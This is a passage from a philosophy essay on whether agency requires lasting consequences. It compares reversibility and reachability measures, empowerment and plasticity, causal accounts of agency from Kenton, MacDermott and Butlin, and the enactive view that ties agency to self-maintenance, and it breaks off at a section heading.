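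These results count against a simple version of the developmental reading, in which a system becomes an agent by living with the results of its actions. Lasting effects can make learning harder, because a system's early mistakes leave it in situations where it learns little. They also give it a reason to learn to recover from its mistakes, which is unnecessary when the environment is reset.

### Reversible, costly and irreversible effects

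Effects that last until someone undoes them differ in how hard they are to undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of language-model agents by this difficulty. Some actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. A reversible action can be undone exactly, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it. A "compensable" action cannot be undone exactly, but the agent can make amends, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email or paying a fee to cancel a ticket. An irreversible action has no acceptable remedy. Zhai and colleagues' examples are settling a payment and deleting unique data without a backup.

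Their main concern is a user who changes the instructions halfway through a task. If the agent has only read files and created drafts, it can adapt with almost no extra work. If it has already sent the wrong email, it must put things right, and neither a better model nor a better plan can remove that extra work. Their proof shows that this follows directly from the definitions, but the result is important for understanding persistence because it shows that what an agent can still achieve depends partly on what it has already done, however capable it is.

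A numerical measure can replace the separate classes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. The discount factor γᵣ is separate from the one in the agent's objective. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state the agent can restore in one step has a reachability of 0.9, and one that takes ten steps has about 0.35. If the agent can never get back, N is infinite and the reachability is 0.

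Some irreversible consequences matter more than others, but a measure based only on whether the agent can return to its starting state gives breaking one vase the same score as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also compare how easily the agent can reach every other state. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent has to push a box out of its way. If it pushes the box to the right, it can later push it back, but it will then be on the other side of the box, so it cannot restore the exact starting position. Pushing the box into a corner is much worse because the box can never leave, which makes many more states unreachable.

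Krakovna and colleagues isolate the agent's contribution by comparing what follows its action with what would have followed if it had done nothing at that step. This excludes permanent changes that would have happened anyway, as when a customer in a sushi restaurant eats a dish from a conveyor belt. The comparison extends into the future because an effect may take time to appear. When an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later and breaks only when it reaches the end.

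Whether an effect is irreversible also depends on who might undo it. Sharma and colleagues describe a fixed robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach. The arm can never retrieve the object, but a person can put it back in seconds. Likewise, the agent cannot refill the empty shop, but the owner easily can. Claims about persistent consequences therefore need to specify who is unable to undo them.

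### Three places where an effect can last

The lasting effects described so far have all been in the environment. An action can also change the agent's stored memory, such as notes or a log of past events, or its learned parameters. The environment, the memory and the parameters can each persist when the other two are reset.

| Where the effect lasts | Example in a shop | What cancels it | If only this persists |
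|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Too much lemonade in the storeroom | Restoring the old stock and balance | The agent finds the lemonade but does not know why it is there |
| Stored memory | A note that lemonade sold badly | Deleting the note | The agent starts again with the old stock but can read about its mistake |
| Learned parameters | A weaker tendency to order lemonade | Restoring an earlier version of the model | The agent orders less but has no record of the reason |

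The advert problem illustrates why the distinction matters. Showing an advert does not change which page comes next, so the environment keeps no trace of the choice. But if the program counts clicks and adjusts its estimates, showing the advert today affects which adverts it chooses tomorrow. It may even be worth showing an unfamiliar advert at a small loss in order to learn how well it performs. If we include the program's estimates in the state, the bandit problem becomes a Markov decision process. Someone who says that an agent's actions must have lasting consequences therefore has to say whether consequences within the agent are enough. If they are, a program that learns from a series of unrelated problems meets the requirement. (For language-model agents, much depends on which of these places their software actually uses.)

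Zhai and colleagues point out that an operator can always roll back a language-model agent's memory, by cutting later entries from the text the model sees, but can only partly undo what the agent has done to the outside world. If an operator cuts an agent's memory back to Monday, the agent may still have to deal with the emails it sent on Tuesday.

The environment can also serve as memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reader who folds the corner of a page instead of remembering its number. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier, and prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without becoming less useful for predicting what comes next.

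Martin and colleagues then trained simple programs to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. A program with 16 adjustable parameters for each action earned more reward on a grid where the shortest path was visible than one with 64 did on a grid without a path. The experimenters had drawn this path, so it was not a consequence of the program's behaviour. In another experiment the path developed during the interaction, and they again found evidence that programs could manage with less internal memory. Whenever a program reached the goal, it returned to its starting cell but kept its learned parameters.

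### Empowerment

Reachability measures whether an agent can get back to a particular state. One can also ask how much difference the agent's actions can make overall. In 2005 three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed a measure of this, which they called empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the environment, to its own later observations. In information theory, a channel's capacity is the most information that it can carry. For n steps, empowerment is

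Eₙ = max I(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; oₜ₊ₙ)

I is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much can be learned about the actions from the final observation. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. If the actions have no effect on what the agent observes, empowerment is 0. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that if the agent can reliably bring about any one of N outcomes that it can tell apart, empowerment is log₂ N bits.

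In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the same three researchers calculate empowerment for an agent on an endless grid. At each step, the agent can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and it can always see its position. After one step it can be in any of 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Over two steps it has 5 × 5 = 25 sequences of actions, but many lead to the same cell, as when it goes left and then right or stays put twice. It can reach only 13 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. For n steps the number of cells is 2n² + 2n + 1. In a state with no exit, every sequence of actions leads to the same observation, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in the introductory survey *Empowerment*, treat an agent's death as such a state.

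Suppose that someone carries the agent back to its starting cell between its first and second moves. Its final position then depends only on the second move, so this reset reduces two-step empowerment from 3.70 bits to 2.32. Without the reset, the first move's effect can last, which adds the other 1.38 bits.

Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the grid. The agent's five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits far from the box and rose to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because there the agent could control the box's position as well as its own. When the agent could not see the box, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it could still push the box. Someone who pollutes a river and never learns of the damage has also caused a lasting effect that empowerment leaves out. Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent has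 the same limit, since it requires an agent to affect what it will later sense.

Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as a property of an agent's "embodiment", but they define embodiment functionally, as just the way the environment connects the agent's actions to its sensors. Their examples include money in a bank account, which increases what a person can do.

### Plasticity

Influence also runs in the other direction, from the environment to the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call an agent's capacity to respond to what it observes its plasticity. They measure it with directed information, which adds up, step by step, how much the observations so far reveal about the next action beyond what the earlier actions already revealed:

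I(O → A) = Σᵢ I(o₁, …, oᵢ ; aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

A program has a plasticity of 0 if it always does the same thing or follows a fixed list of actions regardless of the results. Abel and colleagues use a more general version of the formula that can relate observations in one period to actions in another.

The main result of "Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. The agent turns observations into actions and the environment turns actions into observations, so the same mathematics applies to both. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's moves, Alice's influence on Bob is Bob's responsiveness to Alice. A large pile of chips lets Alice make a wider range of bets, which gives Bob more to respond to.

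Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot have the maximum of both over the same period. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light comes on at random, so the mouse can learn something new from the light at every step but cannot control it. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns from the light only what it has just done. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control and learns something new some of the time. Because the light is either on or off, it can carry at most one bit of information at each step, and the mouse cannot learn anything new about the world from the part of that bit that reflects its own choice.

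One speculative proposal is that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. This criterion requires neither a body nor lasting effects on the environment. A program that chooses adverts according to the page and then observes whether the visitor clicks has both properties, although its choices never affect the next page.

The criterion also excludes cases that seem to qualify. In a fully deterministic environment, such as the simple shop without random resets, each observation follows with certainty from the actions before it, so every agent has a plasticity of 0. Even an agent that looks at the shelves before every decision and chooses accordingly would score 0, because its past actions already determine what is on them. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this result and suggest measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory instead. An agent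 that can remember only its last few observations may learn something from the shelves that it had forgotten.

A system can also have plasticity without undergoing lasting change. A thermostat, for example, responds to the temperature at every moment but retains nothing from earlier readings. The formula can miss lasting influence even when it relates Monday's observations to Friday's actions, or Monday's actions to Friday's observations, because it counts only information that earlier steps have not already supplied. If a shop spends its savings on Monday and sees the low balance on Tuesday, the same balance on Friday adds no new information, so the effect's measured contribution on Friday is 0 even though it has lasted all week. The original version of empowerment is better suited to persistence because it uses only the final observation and does not subtract what the agent saw along the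 way.

### What the measures leave out

Neither measure includes goals. Salge and colleagues present this as an advantage of empowerment, because they can apply the same measure to a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a robot without first deciding what each is trying to do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which compares empowerment with measures of power that do include goals, notes that empowerment's formula contains none. Abel and colleagues likewise intend plasticity and empowerment to apply to an agent whatever its goals.

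Empowerment doesn't measure how much an outcome matters, as the shop example shows. While the shop has stock, the agent can leave it stocked or empty, which gives the agent two outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment. Once the shop is empty, the agent has 0 bits. An agent maximising empowerment should therefore keep the shop stocked, as an agent with γ above 0.4 would. If selling out paid 500 instead of 5, the agent maximising empowerment should still restock, but an agent that wanted money should sell out unless γ were above 0.994. Similarly, a choice between bankruptcy and solvency gives the agent 1 bit, the same as a choice between two equally good brands of lemonade.

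Empowerment also describes what someone in the agent's position could do, not what the agent does, because its formula takes the maximum over all the ways of choosing actions. Abel and colleagues allow for a version that measures a single agent's actual behaviour, but that version makes it more obvious that the measure ignores goals. A shopkeeper who restocks every day scores 0, because the actions never vary and so the observations carry no information about them. A shopkeeper who tosses a coin each day to decide whether to sell out scores more than 0, even though the first shopkeeper's decisions keep the shop in business.

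## Acting because of consequences

A system can affect its environment, and respond to it, without doing anything for the sake of the results. A river wears away its bed and the bed then directs the water, a feedback loop through which past flow affects the river's course for thousands of years. But the river does not cut a valley because of where the valley will lead. For consequences to make a system an agent, they must also explain why it behaves as it does.

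### Systems that would adapt

One way to make this "because" precise comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A system can meet this definition even if the effects of its actions never change, because it only needs the disposition to adapt. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, for example, would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may block a pipe very well because it happens to be the right size, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

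This definition depends on more than what a system actually does. In an earlier proposal from 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues treat a system as an agent if giving it a goal makes its behaviour shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that this test may count the rock as an agent, because the goal "keep the water out" fits everything the rock does.

Their own example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

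pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If an experimenter lowers q, the chance that the cheese is on the right, to 0.1, that figure rises to 0.70. A mouse that knows this will try to go left. It should also try to go left if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that p, its chance of ending up on the side it tries for, falls to 0.25. Trying to go left is then the better way to end up on the right. A clockwork mouse that always tries to go right does as well as the real one until either change happens.

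### The sprinkler and the grass

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, explain the same idea with a garden. Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes his grass green. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, so the simplest graph of the garden is

sprinkler → greenness of the grass

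The graph would look the same if a faulty valve turned the sprinkler on at random. It shows that watering has an effect, but not that Mr Jones waters for the sake of that effect. MacDermott and colleagues therefore give each variable a second node, a mechanism node, which stands for the way the variable depends on its causes. The sprinkler's mechanism node is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's mechanism node is the way the grass responds to water. The full graph has four arrows, and an experimenter could test for each of them:

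| Arrow | Meaning | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler → greenness | Watering affects the grass | Turn the sprinkler on and off by hand |
| Watering policy → sprinkler | The policy decides when the sprinkler runs | Give Mr Jones a different rule to follow |
| Response to water → greenness | The kind of grass affects how green it gets | Plant a different grass and water it as before |
| Response to water → watering policy | Mr Jones waters because of what watering does | Plant a grass that needs less water, tell Mr Jones, and see whether he waters less |

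The last arrow makes Mr Jones an agent in this graph. A sprinkler on a timer has the other three arrows, but it will keep watering a lawn that no longer needs it.

This arrow seems to point backwards, from an effect to the action that produces it, because Mr Jones acts on what he already knows about how the grass responds. He learned this by watching it in earlier summers or from somebody who told him. The test is fair only if he can find out about the change. If a neighbour secretly lays new turf after Mr Jones has set the sprinkler for the night, Mr Jones's failure to adapt does not count against his being an agent.

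Kenton and colleagues use similar experiments to discover what an agent wants. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting the cheese, it would stop adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. It would still adapt to changes in what earns it cheese, as long as its choice had some effect on whether it got any. The cheese is therefore its goal, at least within this graph.

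They prove that their method correctly identifies every decision and goal, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must always choose the best available policy, and the experimenter must be able to change each mechanism in a way the agents can respond to. Real animals and programs are less reliable, and one that fails to adapt may simply have misunderstood the change. MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, with speed as one factor. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur.

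### Learning from past results

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked at how a system came to behave as it does, and not at how it would behave if things were different. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a particular state when a red pellet is in view. At first the bird pecks at all sorts of things, but the pellets taste good, so this state gradually comes to cause pecking. Dretske counts a behaviour as an action if it meets three conditions:

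- An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Dretske distinguished what triggers a behaviour from what set up the connection between the trigger and the behaviour. A drop in temperature triggers a thermostat, but it turns on the heater rather than the garage door because somebody wired the thermostat that way. The bird's internal state now controls its pecking because of what pecking led to before.

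Daniel Dennett asked why learning has to connect a state to a useful behaviour, since evolution and design can do this too. One answer is that without this requirement too many things would be agents, including the thermostat and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself and suggests that agents also need some independence from what their designers knew. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, illustrates a similar idea with a simple game. An attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and a program has to block the attack by moving the same way. The program starts with no information about what the arrows mean and learns this from rewards for successful blocks. The designers chose how the program learns, but its response to a left arrow comes from its own interactions with the attacker.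 Räz argues that a system acquires control over its behaviour only through this kind of learning.

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are still too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to produce the label "panda" in response to an internal pattern that correlated with pandas. It meets all three conditions, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything. In training, it received the correct label after each image, and its answer had no effect on which image came next. A reinforcement-learning program instead receives only a reward and a new state that depends partly on what it just did. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

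A common method, Q-learning, shows how a later result can come to control an earlier action. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by γ. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the action with the highest estimate there. Suppose a shop's freezer is broken. Repairing it earns nothing, but selling ice cream from a working freezer earns 10 at the next step. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program adds the whole correction to its estimate each time. After the first sale, its estimate for selling ice cream is 10. The next time the freezer breaks and the program repairs it, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for the repair is now 9, although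 the repair has never earned anything, and the program will choose it over an action with an estimate of 5.

Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when a system does one thing in order to be able to do another. On this view, a system is an agent if and only if it learned to select its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that programs which use a model of their environment to search through possible futures can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons.

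### The argument from feedback

Neither Dretske's bird nor Mr Jones depends on any particular material for the link between results and behaviour. This suggests an argument against the need for a body:

1. An agent acts because of what its actions bring about.
2. This requires a channel through which outcomes affect its behaviour.
3. The channel can run through software, money or other agents.
4. So an agent does not need a physical body.

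People who think that agency also requires persistent consequences add a stronger premise:

5. The outcomes must outlast the choice.

Premise 1 can mean that an agent acts because it expects a certain outcome, or because similar actions turned out well in the past. It cannot mean that the outcome itself causes the action, because the outcome comes later. Kenton and colleagues' definition allows either reading, whereas Dretske's account requires the past results. Keeping a promise that no longer benefits anybody seems to fit neither reading. But the person would act differently if keeping the promise required it, so the premise still holds if a kept promise counts as something that an action brings about.

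Premise 2 is true only if "outcomes" includes outcomes the agent has never experienced. Mr Jones could have learned about grass from a gardening book, and most people who avoid poisonous mushrooms have never eaten one. An outcome does not even have to happen. The forum post *Feedback is central to agency* describes a self-driving car that plans by simulating the road. The car has an inner loop, in which simulated outcomes affect its plan, and an outer loop, in which its driving changes the traffic it must plan for next. The channel must therefore carry information about what actions would do, but this information can come from the agent's own past, other people or a model.

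The firm that sets its prices is an example of premise 3, since it learns how customers respond from the money they spend. A critic could object that the firm's staff have bodies. This objection doesn't apply to DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games. It received the pixels on the screen and the score, and its only actions were simulated button presses. Those who think that goals must come from a living thing's need to stay alive will answer that the score was the programmers' goal, not DQN's.

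Even if the first three premises are true, they show only that a system can meet one condition for agency without a body. That is enough to rebut people who think an agent needs a body only for the feedback it provides, but not Barandiaran and colleagues, who also require metabolism.

### Must the outcomes outlast the choice?

Kenton and colleagues' example of the mouse casts doubt on premise 5. The mouse makes one choice per trial and then goes back to the middle square, so nothing it does in one trial affects where it starts the next. It still meets their definition if it can learn about the ice and the cheese. To learn from experience, the mouse needs something to last from one trial to the next, but that can be its memory rather than a change in its environment.

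Butlin's account is more favourable to the premise. Butlin holds that programs for solving bandit problems, such as choosing adverts, are generally not agents, because the state of their environment does not change and they have no later situations to prepare for. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a program that is still learning which adverts people click on is an agent, because it would show different adverts if people's tastes changed. Programs do differ in whether they can prepare for later situations, but it seems better to treat this as a difference in how far ahead an agent can pursue a goal than as the difference between having a goal and having none. A diner who tries a new dish each week to find a favourite also faces a bandit problem and is plainly acting, although Butlin could reply that the diner learned to act elsewhere.

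The river suggests that a lasting loop is not enough for a system to act because of consequences. Its course would be different if its bed were granite instead of sand, but this is not adaptation, because the water runs downhill wherever it can in both cases. The river is also not trying to reach the sea. If an engineer dug a shorter route that began behind a low bank, the water would stay in its old channel, while a walker who wanted to reach the sea would climb over the bank. Butlin makes a similar point about glaciers, which interact with their surroundings but are not supposed to achieve anything. The river also illustrates Räz's warning that a system can depend on its history without having learned anything, since centuries of flow have shaped its bed but have not made the river better at anything.

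The thermostat has a loop too, and somebody built it for a purpose. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. If the room is at 18 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, the thermostat turns the heater on, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. The thermostat does not adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

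A dying man uses his last words to forgive his brother. He expects this to comfort his brother, and would have said something else if he had thought it would hurt his brother. He acts because of the consequences, but he dies before he can experience any of them, so for him they are not persistent. This is a counterexample to premise 5 if the premise applies to every action. As with the annulled ballot, a defender can point to the rest of the man's life, in which he also learned what comforts people.

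In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, a perfect copy of a living adult comes into existence in a swamp by chance. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, because he has never learned anything. Kenton and colleagues' definition implies that he is an agent from the first moment, because he has all the dispositions of the person he resembles. For example, he will take another road if someone tells him that the bridge ahead has collapsed.

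Butlin insists on history because an agent's actions can succeed or fail, and in Butlin's view a history of learning sets the standard for success, much as natural selection makes it the heart's function to pump blood. Anyone who thinks that Swampman acts needs another source for that standard. But Butlin's view has the awkward result that if Swampman and an ordinary person walk side by side and both turn back at the broken bridge, only the ordinary person has acted. It also denies agency to a program that learned from labelled examples to copy every move of a reinforcement-learning agent, because the program's training was not sensitive to what the moves achieve.

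A program that is no longer being trained has the history that Swampman lacks, but it may lack the disposition. If someone reversed the controls of its game, it would keep pressing the same buttons. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a frozen policy is in general not an agent, although the training process that produced it is. Butlin concludes that the program is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. But some programs can change their behaviour even when their parameters are fixed. A program that plans with a model of its environment can choose differently as soon as someone corrects the model, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that people can teach a language model some things in its prompt.

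The two accounts give these verdicts:

| Case | Do its effects come back to it? | Would it adapt? (Kenton and colleagues) | Did it learn from the right kind of results? (Butlin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat without its designers | Yes | No | No |
| Program learning which adverts to show | Only as clicks | Yes | No |
| Frozen game-playing policy | Yes, during play | Generally not | Yes |
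| Dying man | No | Yes | Yes |
| Swampman | Yes, from now on | Yes | No |

A continuing loop is therefore neither sufficient for agency, because the river and the thermostat have one, nor necessary, because the dying man does not. A disposition to adapt fits these three cases better. The choice between disposition and history matters for Swampman and for frozen programs, where it depends partly on what one wants to know. An explanation of why a frozen program plays well has to mention the results it learned from, but to predict whether it will find a way around a new obstacle, one has to ask whether it can still adapt.

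If agency is a disposition, premise 5 is false as a claim about what agency is, but systems may still usually acquire the disposition through lasting consequences. Such consequences may also help observers detect it, though less than one might expect. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is inadequate evidence, because what matters is a system's capacity to act under different conditions, and circumstances can prevent it from acting as it otherwise could. For example, we could learn much more about whether a program would adapt from an hour with the controls reversed than from a year of good scores in an unchanging game.

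### Where the observer draws the boundary

The verdict on the thermostat changed when Kenton and colleagues included its designers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency always depends on choices of this kind. They start from four conditions, which they take largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that none of them has an answer until an observer makes some further choice:

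- An agent has a boundary. But when a person feels the way with a stick, one can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the environment.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal graph contains such a source depends on which variables the observer puts in it, as Kenton and colleagues themselves acknowledge.
- An agent has a goal. But one can give a goal to anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing just that, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
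- An agent adapts its behaviour. A program that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in its rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame. MacDermott and colleagues accept a similar view. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a graph that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may have plenty in one that includes his ability to walk around the garden.

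Abel and colleagues hold that we need a frame to judge whether something is an agent, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The argument supports the first claim well, but the second less well. Speed also depends on a reference frame. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts. Physics has exact rules for converting one speed into the other, while Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of their frames, and principles for choosing between them, to future work. Until such principles exist, it remains possible that all useful frames give one answer for a person and one for a rock, and differ only on cases like the thermostat.

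Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) suggest a way to rule out bad frames in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, which builds on Kenton and colleagues' method. They accept that anything counts as an agent if its goal can be one that every outcome satisfies equally, but point out that such a goal can't be used to predict anything. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. This excludes the rock in the pipe. The requirement is not enough by itself, because a goal that every outcome satisfies equally is also compatible with behaviour that changes for no reason, so one still has to name a goal that can be used to predict the changes.

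Jørgensen and colleagues also give a test for an agent's boundaries. In an "actor-critic" program, one part (the actor) chooses actions that the other (the critic) rates highly, while the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part is trying to maximise the real reward, yet the whole program seems to be. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that we may treat the whole as one agent because this simpler description preserves the causal relationships in the detailed one. Grouping parts together does not make them a single agent if the group fails this test. The boundary still depends on the level of description, but the system's causal structure limits which descriptions are acceptable.

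Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, distinguish an observer's model of a system from the system's own organisation. An observer can describe a rolling stone as if it were minimising something, but nothing inside the stone corresponds to this description. In an agent, they argue, the system itself compresses the details of its state into a few summary variables, which constrain what its parts do. They hold that bacteria meet this condition for their own sake, by maintaining themselves, whereas language models have a similar internal structure that engineers designed to serve outside objectives. This is a substantive alternative to the view that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, but observers still have to decide which variables count as the system's own, and Horibe and Suzuki acknowledge that their current measures still evaluate the system from outside.

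Other papers give the observer's choices a smaller role. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats Markov blankets as redescriptions of an organisation that the system already has, and says that having one is not enough to make a system an agent. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes its measurements relative to explicit choices, such as how far ahead to look. It compares systems only when these choices match, and rejects the idea that the results are an arbitrary effect of the observer.

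Whether consequences reach an agent also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Suppose a frozen program runs a shop badly and its developers use the accounts to train a replacement. The losses do not change the program's policy, but they change the later behaviour of the larger system that includes the developers and their training process. The claim that an AI system learns from the consequences of its actions can therefore be true of the larger system but false of the program that made the mistakes.

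## Self-maintenance and the possibility of ceasing to exist

A program that runs a shop can lose money, and a good one will change what it does in order to lose less. A critic can grant this and still say that the losses do not matter to the program. If the shop closes, its owner is poorer, but the program is in the same condition as before. A bacterium that cannot find food dies. On this view feedback is not enough for agency, because only a system that can cease to exist has anything of its own to gain or lose. The argument runs as follows:

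1. An agent's actions can succeed or fail by a standard that belongs to the agent itself.
2. A standard belongs to a system only if the system has to meet it in order to go on existing.
3. So an agent must be able to cease to exist, and must act to prevent this.

Butlin also holds that actions need a standard of success, but thinks this standard comes from what the system has learned. The dispute is therefore about premise 2. That premise leads to the most demanding version of the claim that agency requires persistent consequences, because an action's effects must last and also affect whether the agent continues to exist.

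### From self-production to norms

In the 1960s the philosopher Hans Jonas contrasted living things with things that persist by themselves, such as stones. An organism exists only as long as it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes Jonas's conclusion about metabolism: "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

A few years later the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living systems as "autopoietic", or self-producing. A cell makes its own molecules, including those of the membrane that holds it together. Maturana and Varela did not at first intend this idea to bring purposes into biology, but later writers used it to explain where purposes come from. These writers developed what philosophers call the enactive view, which holds that a living thing's activity gives its surroundings their meaning.

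Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that self-production alone cannot explain how things can go better or worse for a cell. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so a well-fed cell and a cell a few minutes from starving are equally self-producing. The cell also needs "adaptivity", the ability to register that conditions are improving or deteriorating and to respond in time. A bacterium has this ability if it swims towards more sugar while it still has enough to live on. Adaptivity is narrower than adaptation in Kenton and colleagues' sense, which includes a firm that would change its price if its customers changed, whether or not doing so protects the firm's existence.

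### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues start from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They derive three conditions from this idea.

The first is individuality, which means that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody groups them, whereas a cell builds its own boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This is a good argument against the view that observers create all individuals, but it is weaker against Abel and colleagues. They could say that a cell exists without an observer but that someone still has to choose a frame before judging whether it is an agent.

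The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two simple ways of defining this. An agent need not supply the energy for its action, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor can one always find the source by measuring which side influences the other more. Someone who dives off a cliff into the sea and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, and gravity dominates both descents. The difference is that the diver jumped. In symbols, if S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment,

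dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

In the first two equations, each side changes the other. Both equations also depend on background conditions, such as whether the diver's feet are on rock. The letter p stands for the conditions that the agent can alter, and in the third equation the agent's own state alters them. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a background condition or as another variable, so the model again depends on the observer's choices.

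The third condition is normativity, which means that an agent can fail to do what it ought to do, according to a norm that must come from the agent itself. A planet does not meet this condition because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease starts in that person's body, but it is not an action because no such norm applies to it.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

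| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? | Is it an agent here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

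Whether something counts as an agent depends on the interaction. A kitten is not an agent when it is being warmed, but it may be one a minute later when it crawls towards its mother.

Their full definition describes an organisation that would meet all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and helps keep at least one other going, so any of them would run down in isolation. The network also depends on conditions in its environment, and it regulates its interactions with that environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes.

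This definition does not mention chemistry. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they suggest that habits, patterns of brain activity and social practices might also form the right kind of network. An agent in their sense therefore needs something that works like metabolism, but not metabolism itself. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) ties agency more closely to biology, treating it as a major distinction between the living and the inert.

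Barandiaran and colleagues are thus less opposed to agents without bodies than they first appear. But they insist that a model of an agent should include feedback between what the agent does and whether its organisation survives, so that its actions can help or harm its continued activity. They also exclude systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside. That rules out DQN, which optimised a game score and was not damaged by losing.

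### Mortality in formal terms

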